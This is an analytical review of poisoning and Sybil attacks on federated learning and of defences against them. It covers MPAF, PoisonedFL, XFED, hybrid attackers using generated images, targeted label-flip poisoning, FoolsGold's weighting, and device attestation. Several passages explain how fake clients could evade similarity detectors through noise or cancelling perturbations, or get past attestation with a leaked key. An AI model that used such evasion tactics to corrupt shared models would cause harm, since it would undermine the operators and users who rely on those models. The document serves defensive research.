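Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients on three data sets and repeated each attack 20 times. Under plain averaging, which a single attacker can defeat, ten fakes reduced every model to random guessing. The trimmed mean is harder to attack, but on Purchase, a data set for sorting shoppers into 100 types, 100 fakes lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points and 250 fakes by 49. Cao and Gong call these attacks 10 and 25 per cent because they divide the number of fakes by the number of genuine clients. As shares of all clients, the fakes made up 9 and 20 per cent.

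The trimmed mean lost this much accuracy even though the server trimmed exactly as many values from each end as there were fakes, a number a real operator would not know. Suppose all 100 fakes push one parameter up. The server removes the 100 highest values, which are all fake, and the 100 lowest, which are all honest, then averages the 900 highest honest values, so the result is too high. If honest values follow a bell curve, the error is about 0.2 standard deviations with 100 fakes and 0.4 with 250. An error of that size in one round would do little harm, but MPAF pushes towards the same random model in every round. Cao and Gong also tried sending random noise and reversing the model's latest change. These attacks lowered accuracy by at most 4 points under the same conditions, probably because their pushes in different rounds cancelled out.

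Varying the share of clients sampled in each round from 1 to 100 per cent made little difference. Norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a size limit, helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the model reached 85 per cent accuracy without an attack. Under attack it reached at most 68 per cent with any limit, because a limit tight enough to stop the fake clients also shrinks honest updates.

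Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF's updates also partly cancel out, because its push on a parameter reverses whenever the parameter passes its random target. On MNIST, more than 35 per cent of the pushes reversed from one round to the next. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, chooses at random whether to push each parameter up or down, then keeps that direction in every round. It also checks whether the model is moving as intended. If not, it makes the fake clients' updates smaller, on the assumption that a defence is filtering them out. In tests on five data sets, it broke eight defences. Xie and colleagues add that defences with a provable minimum accuracy cover only a small number of malicious clients, which an attacker can exceed by adding more fakes.

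Both attacks were less effective in a later comparison by another team. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested them with 20 per cent fake clients on eight combinations of dataset and model. PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 12 to 51 points against the trimmed mean. Against Multi-Krum, however, each attack lowered it by about 7 points or less in seven of the eight cases. Multi-Krum judges each update as a whole, and a client without data has trouble producing one that looks honest by that test. This suggests that fake clients' lack of data might make them harmless if the operator picks the right aggregation rule.

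### One real device behind hundreds of fakes

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) tested that idea in *Fake or Compromised?* by comparing three attackers. The fake attacker uses MPAF and has no data. The compromised attacker takes over real clients, averages the honest updates they would have sent, and shifts this average in a harmful direction as far as the aggregation rule allows. The hybrid attacker takes over a few real clients and uses their data to train a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its fake clients can then use the generated images to produce plausible updates, and the rest of the attack proceeds like the compromised attacker's.

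The main experiment used CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, which the researchers spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. The server picked 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds. The researchers ran every attack five times, with malicious clients making up 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the pool. By the dilution formula, an attacker who adds fake clients needs about 250 of them to reach 20 per cent, while an attacker who compromises existing clients needs 200.

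They also estimated what each attack would cost, assuming that the attacker can rent hacked devices from a botnet for $1 each and that 1 per cent of those devices have the target app with real data. The compromised attacker rents 20,000 devices to find 200 with the app, and discards the rest. The fake attacker rents 251 devices and installs the app on all of them. The hybrid attacker has to rent about 100 devices to find one with the app, but the other 99 can serve as fakes, so the search adds no cost to an attack with 250 malicious clients.

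The table shows the accuracy under attack when the server used the median. Accuracy was 76.05 per cent without an attack, and random guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Malicious share of pool | Fake attacker | Hybrid attacker, one real device | Compromised attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.94% ($53) | 49.08% ($100) | 48.01% ($5,000) |
| 10% | 49.04% ($112) | 33.53% ($111) | 33.10% ($10,000) |
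| 20% | 32.78% ($251) | 13.29% ($250) | 10.61% ($20,000) |
| 30% | 25.41% ($429) | 10.03% ($429) | 10.00% ($30,000) |

At 20 per cent, the hybrid attacker came within three points of the compromised attacker for an eightieth of the price. That comparison is a little rough, because the hybrid result varied by about six points between runs. The figures are also for the best accuracy the model reached during training, so the final model could be worse.

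The single real device held no pictures from three of the ten classes and only one picture of an airplane, which the generator more or less memorised. Using five real devices instead of one lowered accuracy only a little further, to 11.49 per cent.

The Multi-Krum results are the most direct evidence on whether fakes are harmless. With 20 per cent malicious clients, Multi-Krum lost 3.55 points to fakes without data. It lost 58.73 points to the hybrid attack with one real device, almost as much as the 60.37 it lost to 200 compromised clients, even though the researchers gave the server the exact number of malicious clients in each cohort. Multi-Krum had resisted the fakes only because they had no data, which one real device was enough to provide.

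The attack was much weaker without the generator, though. In a test with 10 per cent malicious clients, five of them real devices, Multi-Krum lost 47.8 points when the fakes used generated pictures, but only 6.5 when the attacker copied the real pictures to all of them. Copies lead to nearly identical updates, which give the attacker little idea of how far an update can stray before the rule rejects it. An attacker with suitable public data could do without a real device, but Mozaffari and colleagues note that such data are often unavailable for a company's private task.

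A low rate of compromised devices is therefore not enough to reassure an operator. If one phone in 1,000 is hacked, the rate is only 0.1 per cent, but the model is close to useless if the service also admits 249 fake clients.

The median also failed when the malicious share was well below its tolerance threshold. When 20 per cent of the pool is malicious, a cohort of 25 has a malicious majority about once in 2,700 rounds, so fewer than one such round would be expected in 2,000. Nearly all the damage therefore happened in rounds where the median's robustness guarantee held. That guarantee limits the error in each round, but attackers who push the error to the limit round after round can still ruin a model.

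The damage was much smaller on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,400 people. With the median and 20 per cent malicious clients, the fake attacker lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on FEMNIST, compared with 43.3 on CIFAR10. The hybrid attacker, this time with four real devices, lowered FEMNIST accuracy by 10.7 points and the compromised attacker by 14.4. A bound of 5 per cent on malicious clients would be good enough for FEMNIST, where no attack at that level lowered accuracy by more than 2.4 points against the median. On CIFAR10, attacks within that bound could still lower accuracy by 28 points.

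The hybrid attack would probably be harder in practice. The attacker tailors its updates to the server's aggregation rule, which a real attacker might have to guess. Both data sets consist of small images, and the paper does not test whether a generator would also work for text typed on a phone. Mozaffari and colleagues also accept Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that nobody can add fake clients on a large scale to services like Gboard or Siri. They see the danger in apps built on other companies' software and in connected devices such as traffic cameras and routers.

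The prices deserve less weight than the accuracy figures, because the eightyfold gap between the hybrid and compromised attacks comes almost entirely from the assumption that 1 per cent of rented devices have the app. The compromised attack would cost $2,000 if 10 per cent had it and $200 if all of them did. At $200 it would be cheaper than the fake attack, because each compromised client also means one fewer honest client. The fake clients in this cost model also run on rented physical devices, so a check that only looks for emulators would not catch them.

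### Poisoned data and attackers who never communicate

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed an attack in which Sybils run the normal training procedure on poisoned images. A malicious client with real images first trains a target model that classifies 1s as 7s. It then alters 32 of its own images of 7s, keeping their correct labels, until ordinary training on them would move the shared model towards the target. The client gives the altered images to its Sybils, which train on them and submit the result. A check of the Sybils' software would find nothing wrong, since only their data are false.

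In the main experiment, 20 of 50 clients were malicious and each created five Sybils. Zhu and colleagues describe this as 40 per cent malicious, but with the 100 Sybils the attacker controlled 120 of 150 clients, or 80 per cent. In the mildest setting, with two malicious clients and ten Sybils in total, the attacker controlled 20 per cent of clients. The server weighted each update by the amount of data the client held, so these shares are only a rough guide to influence. The attack ran for the last 50 rounds of training. When the clients' data were very uneven, the final model put 92 per cent of the targeted images into the attacker's chosen class on MNIST, 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 64 per cent on CIFAR10. A rival attack succeeded more often on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, but an operator would be more likely to notice it because it badly damaged the model's other abilities.

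The experiments show that Sybils can do harm without breaking the training procedure. Because the server used plain averaging throughout, the results don't show how large a share of Sybils would be needed against a robust aggregation rule.

Mouri and colleagues tried to remove a different obstacle, the need for attacking devices to communicate. They point out that 20 per cent of a million clients is 200,000 devices, and that an attacker who coordinates so many needs a command server, whose traffic can reveal the attack. Fake clients take fewer resources but have to pass client verification. In their attack, XFED, malware infects the devices of real users. Each infected device computes an honest update from its own data and shifts it in the opposite direction. The size of the shift is the median change in the shared model over past rounds plus four times the typical deviation from that median,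 which keeps the update within what looks normal. The devices all run the same code, so they pull the model in the same direction without communicating with each other.

With ten of 50 clients compromised on CIFAR10, the XFED attack lowered accuracy by 22 points under Multi-Krum, 51 under the trimmed mean and 68 under FLAME, a defence designed to stop backdoors. On MNIST, compromising 5 per cent of clients was enough to break five defences. Mouri and colleagues also simulated a cross-device service with 50,000 clients and cohorts of 500, where compromising 20 per cent of clients lowered accuracy by 14 points under the median and 16 under Multi-Krum.

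One defence, FLTrust, kept the loss below 9 points in all eight combinations of data and model. The server holds a small trusted data set and compares each client's update with one it computes from that set. In federated learning the server usually has no data, and FLTrust needs the trusted set to be representative. When the researchers skewed the trusted set for Purchase, accuracy fell from 74 to 62 per cent.

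XFED removes the need for malicious clients to coordinate, but the attacker still has to infect the devices. Mouri and colleagues cite Triada, Joker and Stuxnet as examples of malware that spread quietly. These examples show that such malware exists, but not that any of it has reached a fifth of one app's users.

### Rules for a hostile majority

Some rules are meant to work even when most clients are malicious, but they still depend on assumptions about the clients or the server. In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024), the server keeps a list of several models instead of one. In each round it lets one random client update one random model, adds the result to the list, and has all clients vote on which model to drop. With 35 clients, 60 per cent of them malicious, the best model on the list kept at least 71 per cent accuracy on FEMNIST under every attack, while each competing rule fell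 to 1 per cent or less under at least one attack. The server must still know a minimum share of honest clients, because the list needs at least as many models as one divided by that share, rounded down. If 20 per cent are honest, it needs five. This raises the limit on attackers from half of the clients to 80 per cent, but an attacker who can add unlimited fake clients will exceed that limit too. The proof also assumes that honest clients have similar data and that the model is of a mathematically simple kind, and the clients have to pick the good model from the list themselves. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports 96 per cent accuracy on MNIST with 90 per cent of 30 clients malicious, against 99 per cent without attackers. It requires a trusted server with a small clean data set, on which every client must also train. The server checks each client's model on those data with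 a detector trained on known attacks. None of the seven attacks in the test was designed to fool the detector. The server also has to see every model separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Where the fractions come from

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the attacker's share. Mouri and colleagues use 20 per cent by default because earlier work found that attacks need about that many clients to succeed. That is a reason to test 20 per cent, but it does not make an attacker any more likely to control that many clients. Cao and Gong support their assumption by noting that free Android emulators can run many instances on one computer. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls the use of Sybils "as simple as registering multiple 'fake' clients". That may be true of some services, but none of the attack experiments tried to enrol a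 fake client in a real service, and their simulated servers admit every client that the researcher creates.

Cao and Gong disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues about this missing step. They accept that compromised clients are probably rare in a large service, perhaps 0.01 per cent of the total, but argue that fake clients could still be common. Their experiments support the claim that fake clients would do great damage if they got in, but cannot test whether they would get in, because the simulation does not include enrolment.

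The 100 fake clients that reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32 points joined only 1,000 genuine ones. In an app the size of Gboard, the same proportion would require 100 million fake clients, and simulations can't show whether anyone could create that many without the operator noticing.

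## Experiments that detect Sybils by the similarity of their updates

An operator who cannot tell at enrolment which clients are fake may still be able to identify them from their updates. Suppose one person runs a hundred Sybils to make a model read 1s as 7s. All hundred updates push the model towards the same mistake, while the updates of a hundred real users point in many directions because their data differ. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence based on this difference. It gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, so the operator does not have to guess how many attackers there are. The 2020 paper that contains the Sybil attacks on MNIST tests FoolsGold further.

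### How FoolsGold weighs each client

FoolsGold runs entirely on the server and replaces the plain average with a weighted one. In each round it computes, in six steps, a weight between 0 and 1 for every client.

1. Update history. The server adds together all the updates that a client has sent so far. Each update depends partly on which examples the client happened to draw for training, and a sum over many rounds evens this out.
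2. Weighted cosine similarity. For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine of the angle between their histories. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Length plays no part, because a Sybil can stretch or shrink its update freely, whereas turning it away from the attacker's goal weakens the attack. Parameters with more influence on the model's predictions count for more, and the server judges influence by a parameter's size in the model's last layer.
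3. Maximum. Each client gets a score v, which is its highest similarity to any other client. One close match is enough to mark a client, so an attacker cannot dilute the score by adding Sybils.
4. Pardoning. An honest client can resemble the Sybils a little, for instance because it holds real images of the digit they are attacking. If client j has a higher v than client i, the server multiplies i's similarity to j by v(i)/v(j), which reduces it.
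5. Rescaling. The server subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides all the results by the largest of them. At least one client therefore ends up with exactly 1.
6. Logit. The server replaces each result a with κ × (ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5) and cuts anything outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. The operator chooses κ, which was 1 in nearly all the tests. At that setting, results below 0.38 become 0 and results above 0.62 become 1.

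The logit is there because Sybils' updates are rarely identical. If each of 990 Sybils kept a weight of 0.01, together they would have almost as much influence as ten honest clients.

Take two Sybils whose histories have a similarity of 0.95, and one honest client with a similarity of 0.2 to each of them.

| Step | Each Sybil | Honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity, v | 0.95 | 0.20 |
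| After pardoning | 0.95 | 0.20 × 0.20/0.95 = 0.042 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.05 | 0.958 |
| Rescaled | 0.052 | 1 |
| After the logit | −2.40, cut to 0 | infinite, cut to 1 |

The server applies the honest client's update in full and ignores both Sybils.

Pardoning makes no difference to the outcome here, but it would if the honest client had a similarity of 0.7 to the Sybils and a fourth client had a similarity of only 0.1 to every other client. The honest client would then get a weight of about 0.46 with pardoning and 0 without it.

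### Tests on four data sets

Fung and colleagues used MNIST digits, photographs of ten people from VGGFace2, network traffic records from KDDCup99, and 1,500 Amazon product reviews. In the basic set-up, each class of data belonged to one honest client, so there were 10 honest clients each for the digits and the faces, 23 for the traffic records and 50 for the reviews. The attacks ranged from a single malicious client to five groups of five Sybils, each group with a different goal. Each Sybil trained on its own random draws from the poisoned data, so the Sybils' updates were similar but not identical.

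Most of the attacks failed, and the models stayed accurate. In the most extreme test, on MNIST, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils with only 10 honest clients present. FoolsGold works better against large groups because every extra Sybil gives the server another near-copy to compare. When the researchers removed the logit, the 990 Sybils succeeded.

These runs left out the update history and the weighting of parameters, which the researchers tested separately. The history mattered when updates were erratic. When five Sybils trained on one example at a time and mixed some correct data into their poisoned data, the attack succeeded only when the defense ignored the history.

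Real clients often have similar data, so this kind of defence might mistake them for Sybils. Fung and colleagues tested this on both MNIST and the faces, with ten honest clients and five Sybils. They varied each group's data separately, from one class per client to an even mix of all classes. In the most mixed case, only a tenth of each Sybil's data was poisoned. The attack never succeeded on more than about 1 per cent of the targeted images. Even when all the honest clients had the same mix of classes, chance differences in their training kept their updates further apart than those of the Sybils.

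The tests were small, though. None had more than 50 honest clients, and the models for three of the four data sets had a single layer.

### Attacks that FoolsGold misses

FoolsGold is weakest against a single attacker, because no other client sends a near-copy of the attacker's update. Fung and colleagues therefore combine it with Multi-Krum. They tested the combination on an MNIST model attacked simultaneously by five Sybils and by one client whose update led straight to the poisoned model. FoolsGold alone missed the single client, and Multi-Krum alone failed to stop the Sybils, but together they stopped both attacks. However, Multi-Krum needs to know the number of attackers, which the researchers correctly set to one, so the combination brings back some of the guesswork that FoolsGold was meant to remove.

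Sybils can also disguise their updates with perturbations that cancel out. Suppose two Sybils each want to send an update a of length 1. They agree on a vector ζ of length 3, at right angles to a. One sends a + ζ and the other a − ζ. The sum is still 2a, so the attack is just as strong, but the cosine similarity between the two updates drops from 1 to (1 − 9)/(1 + 9), or −0.8. On MNIST this attack succeeded when the server gave all parameters equal weight when comparing updates.

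The remedy is to weight parameters by their influence on the model. Many MNIST parameters belong to pixels that are always black, so an attacker can add anything to them without affecting the model. When the server compared only the most influential tenth of the parameters or fewer, the attack rate fell to almost 0. At around 1 per cent of the parameters, honest clients also started to look alike and accuracy suffered. A softer version, which counts each parameter in proportion to its size, did about as well as the best cut-off. The remedy is less certain for deep networks, because a parameter's size shows its influence only in the last layer, and Fung and colleagues leave the other layers to future work.

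Sybils know each other's updates, so they can calculate their own similarity and send poisoned updates only when it is below a chosen limit. In a test with two Sybils on MNIST, FoolsGold caught them whenever that limit was above 0.27. Below 0.27 they went undetected but could not poison in many rounds, so the attack needed more Sybils. If Sybils poison a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four of them for every honest client that holds data on the attacked class. Fung and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to choose the right limit and number of Sybils without knowing the honest clients' data, but they accept that enough Sybils with a low limit can defeat FoolsGold. An attacker who can easily obtain identities can make up for this uncertainty by adding more Sybils than necessary, so the defence still depends on how hard identities are to obtain.

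FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients. In a test on the traffic records with one attacker, it treated an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker, and the model got worse at recognising that client's data. Pardoning reduces such errors. When the researchers switched it off in another test on the same records, the attack still failed, but the model made more mistakes on the targeted class. Pardoning works because the Sybils resemble each other more than the honest client resembles them. It cannot help two honest clients that are each other's closest match, such as two phones in one household, because their values of v are equal and the ratio is 1.

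A Sybil can discard an incriminating record by leaving and rejoining under a new name, because the server starts a new history for each arrival. Fung and colleagues list this tactic but say that FoolsGold covers only Sybils that stay. The tactic may not weaken the defence much against near-copies, since the basic tests worked without any history, but it does weaken it against the attacks that the history was added to catch. To prevent it, the operator has to stop returning clients from getting new identities at enrolment.

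Phones cause a similar problem without any attack. If a service has a million phones and picks 5,000 per round, each phone takes part about once in 200 rounds, so the server has very little history to compare.

### An independent test with noisy Sybils

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) give the clearest evidence of how FoolsGold copes with an attacker who adapts. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybils joined in round 10 of 50. With FoolsGold and no attack, the model's AUC was 0.889. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

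In one attack, all the Sybils sent the same random vector. FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack, and the AUC stayed at 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60 per cent of the participants. In another, each Sybil added its own noise, σ times the size of the shared vector. The expected similarity between two Sybils is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.99 for σ = 0.1, 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1. In a third, the Sybils trained normally on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table shows the AUC with ten Sybils and the ten hospitals.

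| What the Sybils sent | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same random vector | 0.50 | below 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Random vector plus noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Random vector plus noise, σ = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Random vector plus noise, σ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.90 | failed (0.46 with only five Sybils) |
| Updates from reversed outcomes | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Each rule fails on at least one row, and an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose that row.

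FoolsGold failed at σ = 1 because its scores are relative. The hospitals' updates are similar because they all learn from the same kind of patient. Once the noise had made the Sybils' updates less alike than the hospitals', FoolsGold gave the hospitals the low weights meant for Sybils. In a made-up example, two hospitals have a similarity of 0.9, two Sybils have 0.5, and each hospital has 0.2 with each Sybil. Subtracting each client's highest similarity from 1 leaves 0.1 for the hospitals and 0.5 for the Sybils. Rescaling turns these into 0.2 and 1, and the logit turns them into 0 and 1. In the experiment, five Sybils held a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

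In FoolsGold's favour, Fung and colleagues designed it for attacks with a specific target, whereas random vectors just ruin the model. Tertulino and colleagues also left out its weighting of parameters, though I doubt the weighting would have prevented the failure, because it discounts noise only in unimportant parameters and this noise was in all of them. However, the median and Krum both withstood noisy Sybils that were in the minority, so a server that ran Krum as well as FoolsGold might have withstood the attack.

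### Later detectors

CONTRA, which Awan, Luo and Li published in 2021, also uses cosine similarity and adds a reputation that raises or lowers each client's influence over time. In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared CONTRA with other defences in a test with ten clients, of which 20 to 80 per cent swapped two labels in their training data. The attack's success against CONTRA rose sharply once more than half of the clients were malicious, which Xiong and colleagues attributed to CONTRA's reliance on an honest majority.

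FedLAD uses linear algebra instead of pairwise similarity. The server writes each client's model as one row of a matrix and simplifies the matrix by row reduction, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations by hand. If a model is an exact combination of others, row reduction turns its row into zeros, and the server leaves it out of the average. In tests on two sets of photographs and one of news articles, FedLAD resisted the attack better than the five other defences tested. The attack's success rate still rose sharply once malicious clients exceeded 50 per cent of the total on two of the data sets, and 70 per cent on the third.

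The explanation for these results is not convincing. Ten models with millions of parameters, trained on different data, are practically never exact linear combinations of each other, so row reduction should keep all ten, including the malicious ones. The published procedure treats any nonzero value as a sign that a model is independent. It would remove exact copies, but a Sybil could escape by changing its copy slightly. The experiments include no attacker who tries this.

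In decentralised learning, each participant can compare only the models it receives from its neighbours, so an attacker can place its Sybils far enough apart that no honest participant receives models from two of them. Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that FoolsGold's success in this setting depended heavily on how participants were connected. In their variant, SybilWall, participants pass on signed records of other participants' models, so each can compare clients beyond its own neighbours.

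In a test with 99 honest participants on MNIST, attacks on SybilWall became less successful as the attacker added Sybils, so the attacker did best with few. SybilWall cannot stop a single attacker. Adding the median made SybilWall more resistant but less accurate. SybilWall assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each Sybil. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that a click farm could do so with its many devices, and that noise in unimportant parameters might also make Sybils look different from one another.

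They also object that the number of comparisons in FoolsGold grows with the square of the number of clients. Fung and colleagues measured less than 1.5 seconds for 50 clients, or 1,225 pairs. A cohort of 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million pairs, so the same unoptimised code could take around four hours per round. Faster methods of comparing angles exist, but the server would still have to store an update history for every client that is the size of the model, or at least of its last layer.

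### The conflict with secure aggregation

Similarity scores also require the server to see each client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates because they can reveal a good deal about a client's data, sometimes enough to reconstruct training examples. If three clients send 3, 3 and 4 for some parameter, the server sees only the sum, 10. It would see the same sum if they had sent 1, 2 and 7, so it cannot tell that two of the clients sent the same number. Fung and colleagues assume that the operator has switched secure aggregation off, and any detector that compares individual updates needs the same assumption.

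An operator therefore has to choose between inspecting clients' updates and keeping them private. The choice is hardest for services that use federated learning because they promised users privacy. A check at enrolment avoids the conflict because it examines the client before it sends any updates.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to updates so that they reveal little about any one person, is a possible compromise, since the server can still see the noisy updates. But noise makes Sybils harder to recognise. If each client adds noise of the same length as its update, this roughly halves all the similarities. In the worked example above, the Sybils' similarity would fall from 0.95 to about 0.48, and in the first round FoolsGold would give each of them a weight of about 0.65 instead of 0. Over ten rounds the history would average out most of the noise and bring the similarity back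 to about 0.86, which is high enough for each Sybil to get a weight of 0. However, a Sybil can break the rules and add the same noise in every round so that it never averages out.

Malicious clients can also use the privacy noise itself as an attack. In *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020), 20 of 100 clients added about 27 times as much noise as the privacy setting called for, in a form adapted to the server's aggregation rule. On MNIST, the model's error rose from 3 per cent to 90 per cent under plain averaging, 85 per cent under the trimmed mean and 14 per cent under Krum. To get past Krum, the malicious clients all sent the same update. FoolsGold ought to detect identical updates at once, but the experiment did not include it.

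The defence compares losses (how wrong the model's predictions are) instead of updates. When training slows down suspiciously, the server splits the clients into two halves, averages each half's updates, and asks a random tenth of the clients how well each average works on their data. It repeats this on the worse half until about a tenth of the clients remain, and drops those for the round. In the test this brought the error back to 3 per cent. However, the defence relies on honest answers, and with 20 per cent malicious clients the attacker would control about two of the ten that answer.

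*FLARE*, by Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), also works on updates to which clients have already added noise. It scores each client on its performance, how unusual its updates are and its behaviour over time, and reduces the influence of suspicious clients without always excluding them. To test it, the researchers also built an attack in which a malicious client mixes its honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small, constant push. They report up to 16 per cent more robustness than rival methods in tests with 100 clients, of which 5 to 30 per cent were malicious. An operator would need other evidence that the real share of malicious clients is within that range.

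### What a detector adds to the premise

Of the four claims that make up the attacker-fraction premise, similarity scores can provide evidence against the claim that clients have separate owners. If a server finds 40 clients in a cohort of 1,000 whose histories almost coincide, the operator has good reason to think that one entity controls at least 4 per cent of the cohort. If the server finds no such group, the attacker's share could be zero or 40 per cent, because Sybils that add noise, or that behave well until later, look like honest clients. Zhu and colleagues, for example, began their virtual data poisoning only in the last 50 rounds. A detector can therefore raise an operator's estimate of the attacker fraction but cannot put an upper limit on it.

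Detection rates from laboratory experiments do not bound the share of malicious clients. As with audits, any bound depends on the probability of catching a hostile client. In the hospital experiment, FoolsGold caught all the Sybils that sent an identical vector and effectively none of the noisiest ones. The operator does not know which kind of Sybil it faces, and the attacker can read the same papers and choose accordingly.

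FoolsGold is still useful because it defeats the simplest attack, in which one poisoned client is copied many times, however many copies there are. To evade it, the attacker has to make the copies differ. Adding random noise does this with almost no effort if the aim is only to ruin the model. A targeted attack takes more care, since the noise has to cancel out or stay in parameters that the server ignores.

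Tertulino and colleagues conclude that the server should control the number of identities by admitting only hospitals with a credential from a licensing authority, and should apply a robust aggregation rule to the updates they send. With this gate and the median together, the AUC was 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 Sybils. The gate turned away every client without a credential, so the Sybils never reached the median. This shows that the software enforced the admission rule, but the experiment assumed that the authority is honest and that nobody steals its signing key.

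## Device attestation: how it works and what prototypes show

The hospitals in that experiment could prove their identity with a credential from a licensing authority. Phones have no such credential, but most recent ones contain a secret key that the owner cannot normally read and that Google or Apple vouches for. Device attestation uses this key to sign a statement about the phone and its software.

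### Android key attestation

Android phones keep secret keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, or in a separate security chip called StrongBox. An app can ask this hardware to create a new key pair, and the private key stays inside the hardware. The hardware then issues a certificate that contains the public key and a description of the phone, and signs it with an attestation key. A federated learning server could use this certificate to check a phone in six steps.

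1. The server sends the app a challenge, a random value that it has never used before.
2. The app asks the secure hardware for a new key pair and passes on the challenge. The hardware copies the challenge into the certificate, so the app cannot reuse an old one.
3. The app sends the server a chain of certificates. Each one vouches for the next, from Google's root certificate down to the new key.
4. The server verifies every signature and confirms that the root is one that Google has published.
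5. The server looks up every certificate on Google's revocation list.
6. The server reads the description of the phone and compares it with what it requires.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns against verifying the certificate chain on the phone itself, because a compromised phone can report success. It also warns that the server must read the description from the certificate nearest the root that contains one, because an attacker can extend a genuine chain with another certificate that holds a false description.

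An attestation statement describes the hardware, the system and the app. Google defines three security levels for the hardware. At the lowest, ordinary software signs the statement, so an attacker who controls the system could alter it. The other two levels are the trusted execution environment (TEE), which Google rates as highly resistant to remote attack but only moderately resistant to direct attack on the hardware, and StrongBox, which it rates as highly resistant to both. Phones that launched before Android 7 usually sign with a key that is in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge their statements.

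The description gives the system's Android version, the dates of its latest security patches, and whether the bootloader is locked. The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and a locked one accepts only signed system software. The boot state is "verified" if every stage passed, "self-signed" if the phone runs a system signed with a key other than the manufacturer's, and "unverified" if anyone may freely modify the phone. According to A-SIT Plus, which develops attestation software, a phone reaches the "verified" state when code fixed permanently in the chip verifies the bootloader and the bootloader verifies the system images. The phone then keeps verifying the system's files while it runs.

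The secure hardware depends on the operating system to identify the app that made the request, so the server can rely on that identity only if the boot state shows an unmodified system.

The certificate does not normally identify the individual phone, but two optional features can. The first is a device ID, which an app with the necessary permission can request. The hardware computes it from a secret in the phone, the app's identity and the current 30-day period, so the server could recognise a phone that enrols twice in the same period. A factory reset can change the ID, but only two values are possible per period, so one phone could pose as at most two. The second feature confirms the phone's serial number or its IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. Either would be a permanent identifier, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise of privacy.

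### When Google revokes a key

Google's certificates can be trusted only as long as the attestation keys stay secret. Older phones receive their keys at the factory, and each batch shares one key. Newer phones use Remote Key Provisioning, which gives them short-lived certificates after they leave the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only this method. Remote provisioning lets Google revoke a single phone's key, whereas revoking a batch key affects every phone that shares it.

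An attacker who extracts an attestation key can answer any number of challenges on behalf of phones that do not exist. Under Google's policy, a leaked key always qualifies for revocation, which typically happens within several days of discovery. Revocation can take longer if Google can give the affected phones new keys, and the timing also depends on how many phones are affected. One leaked key can therefore admit an unlimited number of fake clients until the leak is discovered and for days afterward. An operator should check already enrolled clients against each new version of the revocation list, since fake clients admitted before the revocation would otherwise stay.

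In an earlier version of the same page, Google said that leaks affect only factory keys. Google later removed that sentence but still says that the newer method prevents leaks. The page also shows that a server needs maintenance to avoid rejecting honest phones. In 2026 Google moved phones with the newer method to a new root certificate, so a server that trusts only the old root would reject them all. The factory certificates on phones launched before 2021 have expired, but Google recommends trusting them anyway unless they are on the revocation list.

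### Play Integrity

Few operators would want to handle all these details, and *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) recommends that they use Google's Play Integrity service instead. The app requests an encrypted and signed verdict, called a token, and passes it to its own server, which usually sends it to Google to decrypt. The operator therefore receives Google's judgement of the phone rather than examining the evidence directly, as it would with key attestation.

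Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines what a verdict contains. One part shows whether the app and its signing certificate match the version on Google Play, and another shows whether the user got the app from Google Play. The part about the device lists every label whose conditions the phone meets, so it can contain several.

| Label | Condition on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | The phone has an attestation key that traces back to Google. The bootloader may be unlocked and the system modified. |
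| Device integrity | Hardware-backed evidence shows a certified phone with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's own system. |
| Strong integrity | The phone meets device integrity and has had security updates to all parts of its system within the last year. |

The labels give weaker assurance on older phones. On Android 12 and below, strong integrity does not require a recent update, and device integrity can rest on software checks alone if the hardware cannot provide evidence. A server that treats a label the same on every Android version therefore gives attackers a reason to buy old phones. It can avoid this by also requesting the Android version. Apps released for Google Play Games on PC can receive a separate label for an approved emulator on a personal computer, and a federated service that accepted this label as proof of a phone would admit emulators.

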